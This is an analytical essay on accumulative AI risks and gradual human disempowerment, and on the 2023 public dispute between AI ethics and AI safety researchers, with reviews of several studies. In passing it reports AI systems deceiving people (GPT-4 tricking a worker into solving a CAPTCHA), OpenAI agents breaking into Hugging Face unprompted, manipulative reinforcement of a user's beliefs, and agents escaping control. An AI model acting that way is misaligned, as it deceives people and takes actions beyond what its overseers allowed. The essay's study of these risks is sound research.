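Gradual harm may be hard to spot even within one person's conversations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer would have no reason to flag it. But over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps offering them, which makes it harder for the user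 to consider others. Repetition can also help people, and the paper cites research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness, so an evaluator has to show what harm resulted.

### What a list of harms leaves out

A harm taxonomy can cover most of what goes wrong in these accounts. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy has entries for economic loss, loss of agency, and political and civic harm. The MIT repository's category for loss of human agency includes organisations that hand decisions to AI. But these lists don't record how the harms affect one another.

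For example, suppose a society can repair 10 units of damage a year, and manipulation, job loss and surveillance each cause three units. The total is nine, so the society recovers every year. If manipulation makes the other two harms 20% worse, perhaps because people can't agree on what to do about them, the total rises to 10.2 and unrepaired damage starts to build up. If that damage also reduces the society's capacity for repair, the decline will speed up. A list of harms would not distinguish these cases, because it would have the same three entries in both.

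The order of events can matter as much as their total. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, distrust does so much damage because it comes before the blackout, and people need to believe official instructions during the blackout. Norway's history suggests that order matters for institutions too. A country that already has strong democratic habits may cope better with a new source of wealth than one that has yet to develop them.

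Chin's dimensions capture some of this. Chin classifies gradual loss of control, unlike the sudden kind, as multi-agent and non-linear, so analysts need to study interactions as well as individual systems. Chin also traces a pathway in which companies adopt capable AI widely and people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford to survive. Because the hazard is spread across society, Chin expects much of the work of managing it to happen late in the pathway, by making sure people's needs are still met.

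Nobody has yet said how much job loss or distrust is too much. Kasirzadeh leaves these thresholds to later research, and Kulveit and colleagues list them as open questions. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scale for loss of control because they consider it too uncertain.

Kasirzadeh blames part of the problem on separate schemes for social, catastrophic and existential risks, which leave gaps where harms can build up unnoticed. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) also found that few papers on AI ethics or AI safety engage with the other field. A taxonomy would be more useful if it listed, for each harm, the other harms it tends to make worse.

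### Can anyone test the theory?

The idea of accumulation is vague enough to fit almost any news. A proponent could count every scandal as a step towards collapse and every improvement as a temporary recovery. Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that the model is too complex to be useful, and replies that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should develop ways to monitor it. This reply reasonably defends studying the problem, but it does not identify what evidence would prove the theory wrong.

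Kulveit and colleagues come closer to making the theory testable by proposing measures such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of popular culture created by people, and the complexity of new laws. The theory would look much weaker if AI took over much of the economy's work while wages stayed at their usual share of output and voters kept their influence.

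Such measures would still be hard to interpret. Laws can become more complex without any help from AI. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that if someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot use might be a cause of the loneliness or a response to it. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so even with a clear trend, a government could not tell how long it had before crossing it.

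### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that reduces it. People usually resist when a technology takes away their livelihoods. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have more recently gone on strike for rules on AI. Even the expectation of very powerful AI might provoke enough opposition to change how companies develop it. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, since the European Union's stronger protections for workers may help it absorb job losses better than the United States.

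This is a serious objection, but much past resistance worked because someone needed the people resisting. A strike is costly to an employer who can't replace the strikers, and a government is in trouble if its soldiers refuse to fire. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove these kinds of leverage. They also expect countries that restrict AI to come under pressure from rivals that don't. Jedlička concedes that, because of survivorship bias, societies' past success in adapting doesn't guarantee that they will adapt again. Resistance probably has the best chance early on, while employers and governments still depend on people.

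Some people might not want to resist losing control. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once the cars are clearly safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly defended human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

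Castro interprets Amodei as separating the question of whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these questions are hard to separate, because people's power to govern comes partly from their work. A society could hand each task to machines for a good reason, such as safer driving, and still end up with less control than anyone had chosen.

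### How much the argument covers

Critics may also object that calling inequality an existential risk dilutes the term. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this by counting disempowerment as existential only if people lose meaningful influence over civilization and permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. A country where a few AI companies dominate politics but voters could still break them up would not meet this test. Its inequality could lead to an existential catastrophe but would not be one itself. The drawback is that people may be unable to tell whether a loss is permanent until it is too late to act.

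The argument is of little use for sudden disasters, because a developer could not learn from a list of gradual harms whether a model can help design a pathogen or evade shutdown. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi expects gradual disempowerment by default even if AI systems do what their users and developers want, but warns that faster and more dramatic failures could come first. Everyday harms might still affect how well a society copes with such a failure. For example, people who have stopped trusting health officials may ignore their advice in an epidemic.

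Kasirzadeh therefore recommends two kinds of oversight. For accumulative risks, separate bodies would monitor particular sectors and share data about emerging patterns, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she proposes international monitoring of the most advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with emergency plans that governments agree on in advance.

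## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

Kasirzadeh's two kinds of oversight would draw on different researchers, because people in AI ethics know most about harms that build up in particular sectors and people in AI safety know most about sudden loss of control. But the two communities have often treated each other as rivals. In spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, they argued in public over which dangers deserved attention. The argument matters for any shared list of harms, because people on each side doubted that some of the other side's concerns belonged on it.

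### Three statements in spring 2023

In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). This open letter called on developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The letter asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over every job and "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also proposes less dramatic measures, such as independent audits, watermarks that identify synthetic media, and liability for harm that AI causes.

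The first footnote of the institute's letter cited research from both communities, including Bostrom's book on superintelligence, DeepMind's 2021 harm taxonomy and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental impact of large language models. The four researchers who wrote that paper objected to the letter within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) supported watermarks, but argued that talk of imagined "digital minds" drew attention away from present harms, including companies' exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought such talk obscured who was responsible, since the people who build a product are accountable for it, not the product itself.

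Part of their objection was to longtermism, the view that people today should give great moral weight to the far future. They associated the institute with this view and complained that it "ignores the actual harms", according to *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) answered that harms such as discrimination and misinformation were "also deeply concerning" and that people could work on both sets of problems.

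On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The press release calls it crucial to address the harms that people already suffer, but the statement mentions only extinction, pandemics and nuclear war.

The table gives each side's claims in its own words. The critics' words come from three sources: the summary introducing DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*; comments by Margaret Mitchell, one of the four listed authors, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*; and the extracts in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

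| Claim about | The pause letter and extinction statement | The critics |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" the most powerful systems | "The harms from so-called AI are real and present" |
| Priority | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" |
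| Power | "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" | The race to build larger systems is "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" |

The two sides partly agreed about power. Gebru and colleagues also thought that tech leaders should not make these decisions, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley shouldn't either. They had some reason to be suspicious, since Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and some of the people who warned of extinction in May ran the companies building the technology. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the May statement might be more hype. Such interests are a good reason to check a claim, but they don't show that it is false, and many signatories were academics.

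### Is the danger speculative?

In Scientific American, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna accused "AI doomers" of citing "junk science" to promote a fantasy about all-powerful machines. They urged policymakers to rely on research into harms such as more intensive policing of Black and Indigenous families.

"Speculative" can mean that an event has never happened or that nobody has good evidence that it could. Human extinction is speculative in the first sense, but so is every unprecedented disaster, and governments would be foolish to ignore them all. The lack of evidence is a more serious objection. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute could point to a drug-design model that researchers had used to design chemical weapons, and to a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a CAPTCHA. These cases were evidence that early steps towards a catastrophe were possible, but they did not show that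 the catastrophe itself was.

The evidence for those early steps is much stronger now. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and Zhang and colleagues found that models greatly improved novices' answers to biology problems. Nobody has comparable evidence that an uncontrolled system could kill everyone or keep power permanently. Bender and Hanna's objection therefore still applies to extinction, but not to the narrower claim that agents can escape their operators' control.

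Supporters of the letters also argued that ignoring the danger would be reckless even if the evidence was weak. The Future of Life Institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon very capable AI would arrive, but said the implications would be profound if it was right. *Big bang, low bar* criticizes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". As its title suggests, it argues that people should need less evidence to take a risk seriously when the possible disaster is larger.

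As with the safeguards against biological weapons, this is a good argument for precaution, but it doesn't establish how much precaution is needed or whether a six-month pause would help. It also doesn't justify neglecting documented harms, since a government can be reckless about those too.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics of the letters often claim that talk of extinction diverts attention and resources from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives who argue for self-regulation dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts people from real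 harms.

Swoboda and colleagues think the evidence supports neither premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could easily explain both the investment and the alarm. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. These criticisms are fair, but they don't rule out distraction. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter.

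*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested part of the claim. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

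Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed ratings of immediate harms. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because testing many hypotheses makes some chance findings likely.

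| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
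| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, so the experiments are evidence against any large, general distraction effect on public opinion. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. It did not recur in the larger third experiment and may have been chance. The paper's title is still a little too confident, because failing to find a consistent effect does not prove there is none.

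The experiments also leave out much of what critics worry about. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for months. More importantly, critics are partly concerned that the two kinds of risk compete for scarce resources, such as a company's engineers, but participants can rate both risks nine out of ten. The first two experiments included a ranking question, which does force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their main test of the claim on the ratings.

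Participants also thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones, but rated their impact about the same. The public's ratings on a ten-point scale apparently did little to distinguish the severity of a catastrophe from that of reproducing bias.

Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to win support for preventing it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, based on tests of campaign messages, that more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise public concern more. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have practical experience with winning public support but also a stake in the findings.

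The best evidence that work on extreme risks takes resources from work on ordinary harms is circumstantial. In a 2023 *Science* editorial, extracted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. This is consistent with AI safety distracting companies from those harms, but they might have cut the teams anyway to save money. The European Code is a clearer case of one concern losing priority while others kept theirs, though its drafters had legal reasons for demoting discrimination. A better test would compare what similar companies spent on ordinary harms before and after some of them adopted extreme-risk frameworks.

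### How well the systems work

Some ethics researchers argue that people who fear loss of control assume AI works better than it does. Deployed systems often can't do what their sellers promise, and these researchers think a machine that fails at simple tasks is unlikely to take over the world.

This objection was reasonable in 2023 but is now weak for the most advanced systems, such as Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold for cyber attacks. The objection still applies to many systems used in hiring, health care or public services, where the main danger may be that they don't work.

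A system can also be dangerous because it works badly, like a chatbot that gives a child an adult dose. If an official believes exaggerated claims about an unreliable system and lets it make important decisions, people lose some control even though the system isn't especially capable. Gebru and colleagues' warnings about hype are therefore useful to anyone worried about loss of control. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the pause letter also cites, told Reuters that AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. This is close to Kasirzadeh's view that smaller harms can accumulate into a catastrophe.

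### What "safety" should cover

Lazar and Nelson also criticized how researchers and companies defined safety. They considered the main technical agenda inadequate and thought only a sociotechnical approach could limit both present and future dangers. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that this means studying the risks of AI as part of the social systems around it.

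A definition of safety can be too narrow because it leaves out some causes of danger or some harms. The complaint that it leaves out causes is well founded. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineers have long used sociotechnical methods, and Leveson's work on accidents is an example. Even someone who cares only about extinction should want to know whether a laboratory supplier checks its customers or whether an employee can stop a dangerous test.

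The complaint about harms concerns what a law or an organisation is for, so evidence can't settle it in the same way. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety issue, with SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic harm. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* warns that a broad definition puts almost every disadvantage of software into one category, and that conservatives may dismiss the whole field as "woke AI". These concerns are a reason to choose names carefully, but they don't make discrimination less harmful.

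In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) traces the dispute to different ideas of how people can understand an AI system. Many safety researchers take a functionalist approach, defining a system by what it does, so they test it and score the results. Many ethics researchers take a constructivist approach, in which a system's meaning and effects depend on its social setting. A functionalist would measure how often the dosing chatbot gets doses wrong. A constructivist might ask why a health service offered parents a chatbot instead of a nurse, and whose idea of good advice it reflects.

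Johnson presents this as only one interpretation of the dispute. It explains why the two communities look for different evidence, but not why they have different priorities. Two people could accept every test result and still disagree about whether to spend money preventing a rare catastrophe or a common injustice.

### How often the two fields meet

Open letters show what a few prominent people think. To find out how ordinary researchers in each field treat the other, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 research laboratories and individual researchers.

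A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 or 4 counted as high, and the combinations of high and low scores gave four groups. Nineteen papers were excluded because their full text was unavailable.

| Group | Engages with the other field? | Combines their concerns? | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
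|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | About 96% | About 95% |
| Coexistence | No | Yes | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Bridging | Yes | Yes | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Confrontation | Yes | No | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Most papers in both fields, 95.4% overall, were disengaged from the other field's concerns. Of the rest, 72 coexisted with those concerns, 59 built bridges between the fields and 32 were confrontational. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 26 of them were.

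The scoring is less reliable than the percentages suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if they found those reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model.

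They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had first classed as disengaged. If 1% of those classifications were wrong, the model would have missed about 34 papers, a fifth of the number in all the other groups combined. A random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none of them.

"Disengagement" is also a harsh name for what they measured. They describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on robot navigation would count as disengaged merely because it never mentioned discrimination. Without figures for neighbouring fields, it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual.

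The exclusions probably affect the rarer groups more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out work that calls itself "sociotechnical AI safety" because it is unclear how this differs from other safety work, although it is an obvious place to look for links between ethics and safety. They also left out social media and online forums, where people may be more confrontational than in academic papers. The sample did not include the 2023 letters.

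When papers in the three rarer groups discussed the same subjects, they seldom rejected them outright. A second language model recorded 1,254 judgements about particular risks and remedies. The papers supported the idea in 71% of these, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and argued against it in 1.4%. No independent coder checked these results, but they suggest that researchers disagree more about framing and conditions than about whether the risks exist.

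Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of possible pairs of a safety and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. They did not analyse citations, which can show influence between people who never work together.

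The gap is therefore real but moderate. Roytburg and Miller also argue that connections between the fields depend on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers.) But the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled, so nearly all of this concentration arises because a few prolific people connect almost everyone in these co-authorship networks.

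Roytburg and Miller's keyword classification also makes the boundary look less firm than the 83.1% suggests. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. A single paper with one word from each list was enough to count, so the figure doesn't show that half of these authors work across the divide. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which safety researchers use heavily, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included them. The two studies still reach similar conclusions, which makes the separation more credible.

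### Who decides what counts as a harm

Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for the people AI systems affect most, such as migrants under digital surveillance at borders, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatized by filtering AI output. The pause letter's signatories wanted independent experts to audit safety rules and governments to step in if companies would not pause. Neither group wanted companies to decide alone, but companies still write their own capability thresholds and can revise them.

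A shared list of risks can't settle this dispute, because including a risk doesn't indicate how much it matters. The MIT AI Risk Repository has entries for discrimination and for AI systems that pursue their own goals, and people on both sides could accept it without changing their minds. It is useful as a checklist, but it can mislead a government that treats it as proof that experts agree.

A list of AI harms can obscure conflicts over how to address them, such as whether to release a model's weights. Some researchers worry that criminals will misuse models whose weights anyone can download. Others worry about who controls AI and who can afford to use it. Keeping weights secret reduces the risk of misuse but may concentrate control and limit access. Both groups could accept a list that includes misuse and concentrated power and still disagree about whether to release a particular model.

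Remedies for present harms can also conflict with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the finding in DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy that methods for reducing toxic speech made models biased against marginalized groups. A list that recorded how harms affect one another could therefore also record how remedies affect one another and who would suffer.

The names of entries also favour one side of the dispute. Gebru and colleagues would probably object to a category called "AI pursuing its own goals" because it holds the system responsible instead of its developer. An entry could avoid this by naming both the behaviour and the organisation responsible, as the AI Incident Database does for the Hugging Face breach.

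Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest developing a vocabulary that separates disagreements about facts from conflicts of values. For example, people might agree that an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster but disagree about whether that is acceptable. A list that marked such disagreements would be less tidy, but users would know which ones more research could resolve.

### Apart or together

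There are good reasons to keep the fields separate. A specialist in housing discrimination and a virologist need different training and evidence, and neither would gain much from a joint theory of harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that forcing a synthesis could dilute both lines of research. Independent critics are also more likely to object if a company uses the language of fairness to improve its reputation without changing how it works. Confrontation can be useful too, because it makes people explain why they count only some work as "real" safety.

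The case for joining the two fields is that some problems belong to both and get too little attention from either. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample, only six of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group dealt with the safety of many AI systems acting together. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. Roytburg and Miller propose tests in which a model must resist jailbreaks and treat social groups fairly at the same time. This could show whether a safeguard for one purpose undermines the other, which separate tests would miss.

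Researchers can cooperate on measures without agreeing about the future. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues that lawmakers can set standards for failures they can observe without deciding how likely extinction is. In 2023, for example, the pause letter and the reply to it both supported watermarks and holding developers responsible for the harm their systems cause. That June, Nelson and Gebru signed a further statement on AI harms. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson also endorsed a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future dangers both needed urgent attention. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting at Stanford that brought together researchers from the two fields.

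Collaborating on shared problems and researching the rest separately therefore seems better than merging the two fields or keeping them isolated. Their priorities would still conflict. An auditor with one month to examine a model would have to decide how much time to spend testing for bias and how much to spend looking for signs that the model evades control.
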